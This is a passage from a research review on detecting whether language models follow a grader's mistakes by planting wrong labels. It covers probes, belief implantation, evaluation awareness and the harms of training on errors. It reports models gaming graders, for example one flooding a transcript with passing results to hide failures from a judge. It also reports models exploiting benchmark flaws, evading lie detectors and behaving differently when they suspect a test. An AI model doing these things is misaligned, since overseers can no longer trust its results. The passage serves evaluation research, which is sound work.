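Testing probes requires models that certainly encode the correct answer but give a different one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. The training labels were correct when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and followed a systematic error when "Bob" appeared. In Bob's labels, a sum counts as correct only if its first digit is one too high, and a city counts as a capital if it is the largest in its region, which is the same kind of mistake as answering "Sydney".

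Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's questions, where the truth and the model's output agree, so a probe could have learned to detect either one. They then tested the probes on Bob's questions, where the two differ. In the middle layers, the probes' predictions still mostly matched the truth.

They scored each probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then calculated

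gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's own answers to Bob's questions, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on the truth with Alice's questions. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them, so moving from Alice's questions to Bob's lowered the probe's score by only about a tenth of that gap. The 89% is not the share of questions the probe answered correctly, or the share of facts the model knew.

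In a harder test, they trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, and the best method scored 0.79, closing about 75% of the gap. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output, which agrees with Halawi and colleagues' finding that models shift toward wrong answers in later layers.

A tester using planted labels should expect a weaker result than this experiment's, for two reasons. First, each model kept training on correct labels whenever Alice appeared, so tracking the truth still helped it fit the labels, which would not be the case if it trained only on the faulty key. Second, some of the prompts are about whether Bob thinks a city is the capital, so a "yes" may correctly report Bob's opinion without contradicting what the model has learned about the city.

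### When something else is easier to find than truth

A probe learns whatever pattern separates its training examples, and that pattern may not be truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods meant for questions that people can't answer. Some use no labels and look for whatever best separates a statement from its opposite. Others train on easy facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that the result carries over to harder ones.

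One test used school mathematics problems, each with a right and a wrong solution. In the prompt, a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding stray punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement stands out more strongly in the model's activations.

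The result was starker for political statements, each of which had one label for factual accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether the statements were accurate, nearly every method produced labels that agreed more with political leaning than with accuracy.

This objection is serious for planted labels, because "someone agrees with this answer" is very close to "the grader will accept this answer". If a probe's output matches the answer key on a planted question, the model may believe the wrong answer, or the probe may have learned to detect what the grader accepts. Mallen and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by training their best probes on correct labels for the same kind of question. Their methods that used no labels recovered 54% of the gap on the hardest questions, but only 15% and 36% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's.

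The methods also didn't detect when a question had no right answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed political opinions in with the mathematics, and the methods' confidence was about as high on the opinions as on the solutions, so a confident reading doesn't guarantee that the model knows the answer.

Fine-tuning models to recognise their own lies doesn't solve the problem either. When Hopkins and colleagues tried it, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training set, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other types, barely better than asking the model. The models seem to have learned what each type of lie in the training set looked like.

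A tester who planted the wrong labels knows the right answers, so they can at least check a probe on a case where the model is known to be deferring. Before any training, the tester can tell the model to answer from a list that gives some wrong capitals, and see whether the probe still picks out the right ones. If it doesn't, the probe can't show that training changed the model's belief.

### How deep does a false fact go?

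Some researchers try to change what models believe, and their work shows what a real change of belief looks like. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in a 70-billion-parameter model, usually one at a time. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They compared a persuasive system prompt, direct editing of the model's parameters, and fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that presented the false fact as true.

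They tested whether the model used the fact in tasks that depended on it only indirectly, such as writing software for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the model to defend the fact, and examined its activations. Editing the parameters worked poorly in all of these tests. Prompted models and those trained on documents both used most of the false facts in the indirect tasks, so these tasks alone would not have distinguished the two.

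Slocum and colleagues challenged the models by telling them that their training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles. Prompted models often gave up the false claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept it. The same happened when a second model argued against the claim over four turns of conversation. Giving one of the trained models more time to think made almost no difference.

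Standard probes failed the check on known deference described above because they did not separate the two groups. The probes were trained on ordinary true and false statements, and in both groups they classified most of the implanted facts as true and the original facts as false. They therefore gave much the same results for a prompted model that would drop the claim under questioning as for one that would defend it.

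Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. These probes detected most of the implanted facts. The ones they missed had been implanted by training on documents: all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended, and three of five plausible earlier ones. Detecting the other implanted facts doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them, because the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up on that.

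Belief in the most implausible facts was the most fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. There was therefore no single answer to whether the model believed the law.

Planted labels are usually wrong answers to questions the model can answer reliably, so they are more like these implausible facts than like news absent from its training data. That makes a deep change of belief less likely. A few wrong labels are also a much weaker influence than 40,000 consistent documents. Both points favour memorisation or deference as the reason a model repeats a planted label, but none of these experiments measured how deeply a model believes a wrong label it trained on.

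Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a single model believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. One such fact was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They tested this belief indirectly by asking how high Canada's capital is above sea level. They counted the model as believing the fact only if it acted on it and neither its reasoning nor its answer mentioned the prompt as the source.

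By this measure, the original 8-billion-parameter model believed 9% of the facts on simple questions. In the harder evaluations it often went along with a false fact but almost always said where the fact had come from, which is open deference. After training on documents about 10,000 other false facts, each with its own tag, the rate on new facts rose to 86%. The trained model still gave in to contradiction more easily than models trained on documents about a single fact.

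Sutradhar and Roger also translated activations from the middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "incorrect". These terms came up often when the original model processed a false fact. In the trained model, they were about as rare for the false fact as for a true one, which suggests that the model no longer registered the false fact as false. Sutradhar and Roger say that behaviour alone can't establish belief, and they don't claim that the model believes the facts about its own situation, for which they measured only behaviour.

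They then used reinforcement learning to penalise the model for mentioning the tag. It mentioned the tag less, but it may have learned only to stop citing its source, without changing what it believed. The same could happen with a planted answer key. If the grader marks down any answer that mentions the key, the tester loses one of the few visible signs that a model knows better.

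## Can a model learn to recognise the planted labels?

A model can learn to recognise planted labels if they differ from the grader's ordinary mistakes in a way it can detect. A low rate of matching the planted labels then has two possible explanations. The model may answer truthfully whatever the grader accepts, or it may answer truthfully only on the planted items and follow the grader everywhere else. Both kinds of model get the same score on the test, but the second will repeat the grader's own mistakes.

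To follow the grader undetected, a model has to tell the errors the tester planted from the grader's own, and copy only the grader's. Seeing that a label is wrong isn't enough, because any model that knows the capital of Australia can see that an answer key listing Perth is wrong, whether or not the tester planted the error.

The model also needs a reason to treat planted labels differently. The grader accepts the planted answer, so a model trained only to maximise its mark on each question would give that answer even after recognising the plant. It would avoid the planted answer only if failing the test had some further consequence, such as retraining, or if it had learned to behave well in situations that look like tests. It could learn that habit without scheming. For example, a model that developers have often penalised for falling into obvious traps may have learned to avoid only those.

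### How recognition hides a grader-tracking model

Take the grader-tracking model from the third section, which matches 50% of the plants when an honest model matches 5%. Suppose it recognises a share *r* of the plants, answers those as an honest model would, and treats the rest as before. Its match rate is

50% × (1 − *r*) + 5% × *r*.

| Share of plants recognised | Match rate | Chance of at least five matches in 20 plants |
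|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 99% |
| 25% | 39% | 94% |
| 50% | 28% | 68% |
| 75% | 16% | 22% |
| 90% | 10% | 4% |
| All | 5% | 0.3% |

The test still works fairly well when the model recognises a quarter of the plants, but hardly at all when it recognises three quarters. Adding plants helps, though no number is enough to catch a model that recognises them all. With 100 plants and a threshold of twelve matches, the tester would have about a 90% chance of catching a model that recognises three quarters of them.

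A tester who knew *r* could correct for it. If *m* is the observed match rate, the rate on unrecognised plants is (*m* − 5% × *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*). When *r* is 75%, this turns the 16% in the table back into 50%, but it also multiplies the uncertainty in *m* by four. *r* is also hard to measure.

### What gives a plant away

The most obvious sign that a label was planted is an error this grader would be unlikely to make. A tired person might list Sydney as Australia's capital, but hardly anyone would list Lagos.

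A planted error that looks ordinary can also stand out because of where it appears. If a labeller slips mainly on long documents, a wrong label on a two-line email is unusual. Suppose the labeller mislabels one in every 1,000 short emails and the tester plants ten more wrong labels among them. Ten of every eleven wrong labels on short emails are then plants, so a model that treated them all as plants would rarely be wrong. If the labeller mislabelled 30 in every 1,000, only a quarter of the wrong labels would be plants, and a model that treated them all as plants would also answer truthfully on the 30 natural mistakes.

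Reusing gold questions is a familiar problem in paid labelling. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018) found in *All That Glitters Is Gold* that workers who cooperate can learn to recognise them. A language model might likewise have seen planted labels from earlier tests in its training data.

Wording can also give away planted labels, particularly when another language model writes them. Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model easily told simulated conversations from real ones. It suggests that text written by language models contains small clues of style and plot that are hard to remove even with extensive prompting. The setting may also look artificial, for example if the user has no history and the files contain no one's real work.

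AI systems already get past traps that researchers designed for people. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI agent that answered surveys as an invented person and passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. An agent can pass an instructed-response item, which tells the respondent what to answer, without recognising it as a check. But the agent also got past questions that are easy for a language model and too hard for nearly any human, which required it to hide that it could answer them. That is closer to what a model would need to do with a planted label, although Westwood's agent was instructed to pass for human and a model that meets a planted label is not.

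### Wrong labels leave a trace in the network

Someone with access to a network's parameters can often find the wrong labels it has memorised. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses each training example's gradient, which shows how every parameter would have to change to make the example's label more probable. Once a network has memorised a label, little needs to change, so the gradient is small whether the label is right or wrong. Li and colleagues therefore ignored the gradient's overall size and looked at which parameters would change most.

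A picture of a cat labelled "dog" has an unusual pattern. The network still processes the picture as a cat, but the correction it receives is the one for "dog", so the pattern fits neither the average cat nor the average dog. For any label *y*, they calculate

margin(*y*) = similarity to the average pattern for *y* − greatest similarity to the average pattern for any other class.

Their procedure, the label-swap audit, finds the other class that the example most resembles, relabels the example as that class and recalculates the margin. If the margin goes up, the audit flags the original label as wrong. The audit doesn't need correct labels for comparison.

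In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures that people had labelled, 40.2% of them wrongly, until the networks predicted 99–100% of the wrong labels. The margin still separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.94–0.96, compared with 0.73–0.76 for the loss. For one type of network, the audit flagged 72% of the wrong labels, and 97% of its flags were correct. Flagging pictures where the network's prediction differed from the label found just 1% of the wrong labels.

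The audit can often identify the correct label also. Across 19 sets of noisy labels, the class it proposed for a mislabelled picture was correct in a median of 73% of cases.

This result shows that a trained network carries information about which of its labels were wrong, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information. The audit computes gradients for thousands of examples and compares them with class averages, and the network does neither when it classifies a picture. The same networks still gave the wrong labels almost every time. The wrong labels were also the annotators' own mistakes, so the result doesn't show that gradients would distinguish planted labels from natural mistakes, as a model would need to do to get round the test.

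### How often models notice a test

Models often notice that they are in a test, even if they can't tell which item is the trap. The highest recent figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

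Three sources give figures for other Claude models. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, quotes the institute's earlier tests of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 includes a later set. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's measurements of Mythos 5.2.

| Measurement | Model | Result | Earlier model | Reported by |
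|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified tests | Opus 4.6 | 80% | 72% | IAPS |
| Disclosed that it suspected a test | Opus 4.6 | 2.3% of interactions | 11% | IAPS |
| Told real sessions from synthetic copies of the same tasks, when asked | Opus 4.8 | 79% | 68% | Anthropic |
| Mentioned a possible test without prompting, in a test of sabotage | Opus 4.8 | 26.3% | 21.7% | Anthropic |
| Showed internal signs that test awareness had shaped a choice | Mythos 5.2 | 43% of transcripts | 36% | cheema |

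These rates measure different things, and they depend heavily on the test. Opus 4.8 raised the possibility of a test 26.3% of the time in one of the institute's set-ups but 1.2% of the time in another, where it had to continue from actions already under way. The figures for Opus 4.6 are the most worrying for testers because the model got better at identifying tests while disclosing its suspicion less often. Searching its answers for remarks about a test would have missed most of the cases where it could identify one.

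Noticing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. The 43% figure comes from a judge model, which used readings of Mythos 5.2's internals to decide whether awareness of a test had affected a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how, or how much, the choices changed.

Anthropic tried to measure how awareness of a test affects Opus 4.8's behaviour by suppressing activation patterns linked to tests and monitoring in 200 simulated scenarios. The model mentioned tests less and misbehaved moderately more, including more unprompted deception. Suppressing unrelated patterns mostly had a smaller effect in the same direction, and all the interventions made the output worse, so part of the change probably came from the disturbance itself. Anthropic tentatively infers that awareness of a test makes the model slightly more honest and thorough.

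A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 comes closer to the pattern that would make planted labels misleading. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model honeypots, which are tasks with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. It cheated on about 10% of runs, and nearly all of the cheating happened in two environments. The next most honest model, Opus 5.5, cheated on about 30%. But on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaws by moving work outside the part of the program that the benchmark timed and by tailoring its solution to the test cases.

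peralice then took a honeypot on which Fable 5.2 did cheat and added one line to the prompt, which said the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

The experiment took a couple of days and used one honeypot and one ordinary task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The extra line may also have reminded the model of the rules, as the notice about an auditor may have done in Ozer and Nti's experiment. Still, if Fable 5.2 treats planted labels as it treated the honeypot, a low match rate would be weak evidence of how it handles a grader's real faults.

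### What Opus 4.8 worked out about its graders

A model might also learn to spot planted labels by forming a detailed picture of its grader, and Opus 4.8 showed signs of this in training. Anthropic had a model review several hundred thousand transcripts from that training. In roughly 0.1% of episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task. Sometimes it submitted an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong, because of what it assumed about the grader. It also sometimes speculated that a task might be a trap.

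In one task, Opus 4.8 had to schedule a lesson to appear on a date that had already passed. The sensible response was to ask the user about the date. Instead, the model speculated that the grader's clock might be running behind and considered how to satisfy such a grader.

While Anthropic's staff were using Opus 4.8, it also got around a judge model. The judge kept rejecting the work because it saw failing tests in the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript. Opus 4.8 opened the script that produced the rejection message, concluded that the judge was wrong, and filled the transcript with passing results until the failures were too far back for the judge to see. Anthropic describes such attempts as very rare.

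Written reasoning probably understates how often a model thinks about its grader. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of training episodes, translated the model's activations at fifty points in each into short descriptions, and used a classifier to look for thoughts about grading. It found them in around 5% of episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. In 0.5% of episodes, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader, although some of those prompts did mention grading. Anthropic doesn't consider these rates precise, and thinks 5% may be too low because it looked at so few points. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, argues more generally that the card underestimates test awareness.

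Anthropic found no clear instances of this written reasoning in the finished model, which also misbehaved less than earlier ones. But Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview review a draft of the assessment, and one criticism in the review was that no evaluation had specifically tested whether the model games its training. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements. Planted labels could provide such a measurement, but models that already suspect traps are the most likely to recognise the labels.

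### Training against the detector

A developer who finds that a model follows its grader will be tempted to train this out by penalising the model whenever a planted label or a probe detects it. The model can then avoid the penalty either by becoming truthful or by evading detection. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies when each happens.

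Cundy and Gleave built a set of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, a company's chief financial officer asks an app's AI system whether anything has gone wrong with its recommendations. The system can admit that it showed unsuitable content to children, or deny that anything happened. They used 5% of the examples to train a probe as a lie detector, then used its verdicts when labelling the rest. An undetected lie was worth 2, a truthful reply 1 and a detected lie −1. These values represent cheap labellers who prefer the lie unless the detector flags it, in which case a more careful labeller checks the reply.

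If the detector catches a share *t* of all lies, a lie picked at random is worth on average

2 × (1 − *t*) − 1 × *t* = 2 − 3*t*.

A truthful answer scores 1, so lying at random scores higher on average only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. But a model that discovers a kind of lie the detector misses can score 2 every time, however well the detector does on other lies.

Whether models discovered such lies depended on the training method. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model learns from replies it generates itself. Some models trained this way evaded the detector and lied in more than 85% of their replies. With DPO, the model learns from fixed pairs of better and worse replies, so it has little chance of discovering a new kind of lie. Models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time when the detector was about as accurate as a developer could expect.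 GRPO also produced honest models if the detector caught enough of the lies, or if training penalised the model strongly enough for diverging from its starting point.

The lies in this experiment directly contradicted the prompt, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters, so the thresholds may differ for subtler lies and larger models. The detector read the activations of the original model, not those of the model in training, so the trained models could evade it only through what they wrote. If the detector had read the model in training, the training could also have changed the activations.

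The effect of penalising a model for matching planted labels similarly depends on whether the model can recognise them. If it can, it can avoid the penalty and still get the grader's reward for copying natural mistakes. If it can't, the penalty makes copying less rewarding in every case.

Test results can also leak into training by accident. Anthropic reports that technical errors exposed Opus 4.8's written reasoning to training feedback in about 0.1% of episodes. Anthropic then tested whether the model had become better at controlling what it writes while reasoning, and found it was among the worst of its recent models at doing so. This result is reassuring only for exposure on that small a scale.

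### What the tester can do

Copying the grader's real mistakes closely is the best defence. A model that can't tell plants from real mistakes can't treat them differently, so if it answers truthfully on the plants, it should also do so on the real mistakes. But experts first have to find enough real mistakes to copy. Natural-looking errors also tend to have a higher honest rate. With 20 plants, if that rate were 15% instead of 5%, the tester would have to raise the threshold from five matches to eight to keep false alarms below 1%. The chance of catching the grader-tracking model would then fall from 99% to 87%.

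A tester who knows some of the grader's natural mistakes could check the planted copies by running the label-swap audit on both. If the audit flags the copies far more often than the natural mistakes, the copies are probably too crude.

The setting has to be realistic as well. Anthropic made some of its tests by adding a few turns to its staff's real programming sessions, and Opus 4.8 found these harder to tell from ordinary use than fully simulated tests. Anthropic warns that the real material may have influenced the model's judgement more than the few artificial turns did. In a separate check, an investigator model simulated whole sessions based on real ones. About 30% of these scored no higher than the typical real session on probes for test awareness, whereas about 50% of perfect copies would have. Using real sessions also means using somebody's private work.

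Writing new plants for every test avoids the problem of reuse, but takes more writing and checking. Keeping plants rare makes any given error more likely to be the grader's own, but it requires a lot of data: at one plant per 1,000 items, a test with 100 plants needs 100,000 items. Rarity is hardest to achieve with patterned plants, because they have to cover most examples of their kind. Yue and Vance's twelve wrong verdicts on former states were few, but they formed a conspicuous pattern in the grader's labels. Such a pattern is less of a problem when the grader's natural mistakes cluster in the same way, as the strict judges' rejections did.

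Testers can also hold back a set of planted labels that they never publish, train on or use to choose between versions of a model. If a model matches the held-back labels much more often than the familiar ones, it has probably learned to recognise the familiar ones. Similar rates are less informative, because the model may recognise both sets by the tester's style. Having different people write the two sets helps. A held-back set also becomes less useful once a developer changes a model in response to the results, because the set has then influenced training even though the model never saw it.

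An easier check is to run the same plants with and without a line announcing a test, as peralice did. If the match rate falls when the line is added, the model behaves differently when told about the test. If the rate is low both with and without the line, the model may be truthful in both conditions, or it may have recognised the plants without being told.

The most direct check is to ask the model to tell planted labels from the grader's natural mistakes. Picking them out from correct labels would show only that the model knows the answers. A tester could show the model 20 pairs, each with one planted label and one natural mistake, and ask which was planted. A model that guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. But 20 pairs would usually miss a modest ability. A model that can pick the planted label 60% of the time would reach 15 in only about 13% of tests. With 200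 pairs and a threshold of 115, the test would detect that ability nearly 80% of the time.

A model that succeeds at this task can recognise the planted labels when asked, but it may not look for them otherwise. A model that fails may be doing so deliberately. Anthropic concedes that a malicious model could easily do badly on purpose when asked to tell tests from real use. Testers can partly address this by asking other capable models the same question, since those models have less reason to hide what they notice. The transcripts should stay out of later training data, because a model trained on them would learn what the planted labels look like.

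## What does training on planted errors do to a model?

Planting wrong labels in training can damage the model the tester wants to measure. A few scattered errors usually do little harm, but errors that follow a pattern or reward the model's existing mistakes can do much more damage. A developer should test the second kind on a copy and keep them out of any model that people will use.

### Models that improved on wrong rewards

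Some models improve even when the rewards are wrong or random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, by reinforcement learning with five kinds of reward. They measured how much its accuracy rose on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 points |
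| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance: every response had a 50% probability of a reward | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Shao and colleagues trained the model only on problems where its most common answer didn't match the official one, and rewarded it for giving that wrong answer.

General-purpose Qwen models also improved when trained on wrong answers. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly improved very little or got worse. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains nearly disappeared on a 2025 competition newer than the model, where the rewards that didn't depend on the right answer changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

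Shao and colleagues point to the model's existing habit of working through problems by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training on wrong or random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90% or more. If both accuracy rates had stayed the same, this shift would explain only 8 to 12 percentage points of the gain, so something else must have improved too.

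A random reward can strengthen a model's habit even though it carries no information about which answer is correct. The training method caps how far each update can change the model's probabilities. A revised version of Shao and colleagues' paper shows that this cap can favour behaviour that was already common. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that, with the cap, random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are.

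Other researchers suspect that the model had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to test problems in the model's training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces how such rewards can switch a Qwen model from reasoning to memorised answers. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that training should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without any training.

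These explanations are compatible, and most of them attribute the gain to something the model had already learned. The wrong labels may therefore have done harm that the gain hid.

### The cost of labels that really are wrong

Many of the "wrong" labels in that experiment were right. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of them and found eight correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and the checking software sometimes rejected right answers written in a different format. After a fuller check, Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the labels and trained the same model on the rest.

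When trained on labels that were now all wrong, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on right labels, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on competition problems. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the gap on MATH-500 had been 5 points. The model trained on wrong labels still did at least as well as the untrained one on a single attempt, but it solved fewer problems when both had several attempts.

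Zhu and Kang also varied the share of wrong labels. The loss grew from 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong to 9.8 when all were, and they conclude that no level of error is safe. But the smallest share they report is 10%, far more than most testers would plant. If the loss is proportional to the share of wrong labels, it would be about 0.15 points at 1%, which is too small to detect with 500 problems.

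Real mistakes by human labellers also lowered models' scores. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found that 372 of them (62%) needed correction. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected examples than on the originals.

Models tolerate random errors in a grader's verdicts much better. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that the effect of such errors depends on

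*J* = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted.

A perfect grader has a *J* of 1. As *J* falls towards 0, learning slows. At 0 it stops, and below 0 the model gets worse. Flipping 1% of a perfect grader's verdicts gives a *J* of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so learning would be about 2% slower. Flipping 40% gives 0.2, and *Checking the Checkers* cites a Qwen model trained that way that still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. The formula doesn't fit every model, since a Llama model collapsed with 30% of verdicts flipped.

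*J* is also an average over all questions. On a question with a planted label, *J* is negative because the key marks the right answer as wrong and a wrong answer as right. Training pushes the model toward the wrong answer on that question even while its overall accuracy improves.

### From wrong advice to wider misbehaviour

Training on wrong answers can also change how a model behaves on other subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained copies of OpenAI's o3-mini with graders that rewarded inaccurate answers. Each copy trained in one domain: computer code, health, law or car maintenance. The researchers gave the models 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

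Misalignment increased as the models learned to give inaccurate answers. The misalignment was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. The reward was only a number, so the models had not simply copied malicious text.

Supervised fine-tuning had a similar effect on GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues used 6,000 wrong answers in each of several domains, including mathematics and science. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, which is a concern for testers who try to make planted errors look natural.

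Wang and colleagues attribute this to the many kinds of character that models learn to imitate from their original training text. Imitating a character who gives bad advice makes the wrong answers more probable, so training on those answers strengthens the whole character, including its other behaviour. The researchers found an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona". Increasing its activity made the original model misaligned, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better.

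Wang and colleagues also mixed right and wrong answers to find out what share of wrong ones causes misalignment. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code it took 75%. They warn that smaller shares might also be harmful. The toxic-persona feature was already more active when 5% of the answers were wrong, though the model still scored zero for misalignment.

Planted labels usually make up less than 5% of the training data. Many of them, such as one listing Perth as Australia's capital, are less suggestive of a malicious character than telling a patient never to see a doctor. The risk is greater when a tester plants errors in medical advice or teaches a model to cheat on software tests. Models that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though they didn't become broadly misaligned.

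Even a small share of bad examples can matter when reinforcement learning follows. In a study covered by *Checking the Checkers*, six models first learned from worked examples, 1.2% of which cheated the grader. Two of the six started cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models trained without those examples also learned to cheat, but their performance only stopped improving. With so few models, this is weak evidence that the examples made the outcome worse.

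Later training on right answers may not repair the damage. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, then applied reinforcement learning. When the solutions were correct and used 16 different approaches to each problem, the model solved on average 48.1% of test problems within 64 attempts, compared with 44.2% after reinforcement learning alone. When the varied solutions ended in wrong answers, the model did worse on all six benchmarks than with reinforcement learning alone, and adding more approaches didn't help. Every solution in that version was wrong, so the result may not apply to data with only a few planted errors.

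### Errors where the model is already wrong

The effect of a 5% label error rate depends on which labels are wrong. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 training questions correctly, and 50 of the labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, about ten fall on the 200 questions the model gets wrong, so training can still correct the other 190 mistakes. If all 50 fall on those 200 questions and match the model's own wrong answers, training can correct only 150 mistakes and reinforces the other 50.

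Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because if the wrong label is an answer the model often gives, the model earns rewards immediately. When Zhu and Kang used the model's own wrong answers as labels, its average reward during training was 149% higher than with right labels. Its answers also became shorter and less varied, so it was less likely to come across the right answer. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop".

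Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026), in *SIMIT*, measure the overlap between label errors and model errors as

δ = P(wrong label | model wrong) − P(wrong label | model right).

A δ of zero means that label errors are as common on questions the model gets right as on those it gets wrong. The comparison covered five ways to improve BAGEL-7B, a model that handles text and images, without human labels. Four of them reward the model for agreeing with its own most common answers or its own judgement. The fifth, SIMIT, has the model write practice questions, choosing each answer before making the matching picture. A separate model checked whether the resulting labels were correct.

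| Method | Wrong labels where the model was wrong | Wrong labels where the model was right | δ | Average relative gain on 17 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRV | 85.0% | 5.9% | +79.1 points | 2.07% |
| EMPO | 69.2% | 25.4% | +43.8 points | 1.82% |
| TTRL | 61.5% | 21.7% | +39.9 points | 0.59% |
| SRLM | 54.5% | 32.3% | +22.3 points | 0.87% |
| SIMIT | 6.3% | 12.8% | −6.5 points | 6.39% |

SIMIT has the least overlap and the largest gain, but it also has far fewer wrong labels (12%, against 33–38% for the others). Among the other four methods, TTRV has the most overlap and still improves the most. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that overlap itself causes the harm. That claim depends more on the reasoning above and on one example from the same work, in which BAGEL-7B often called answerable questions about photographs "unanswerable". On one benchmark, that was its majority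 answer in 99.2% of TTRL's training steps, so the method had almost no chance to correct the mistake.

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trained a model called Laya to choose among options for a message. It estimates that evenly spread errors in 3.5% of the labels would lower accuracy by 0.1 points, while swaps between easily confused options in the same share of labels would lower it by 1.3 points. Both figures are interpolations between single training runs. Swaps of this kind also tend to fall on items the model is more likely to get wrong. Laya was wrong on 39.9% of the items where two labellers disagreed and 12.2% of the others.

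One of Zhu and Kang's results seems to conflict with this. When they replaced every label with a random answer, such as a whole number between 1 and 1,000, the model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained version, which was worse than when it trained on its own wrong answers. This is probably because the model's own wrong answers often follow mostly sensible reasoning, which still earns a reward, while the model can match a random number only by luck. Errors unrelated to the model's mistakes are therefore safe only if most of the other labels are right.

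Testers can avoid most of the overlap by planting errors only on questions the model answers reliably. Imitating an overseer's mistakes on hard questions makes the test more realistic, but also more likely to reinforce what the model already gets wrong.

### Throwaway copies and other precautions

| Option | Risk to the released model | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
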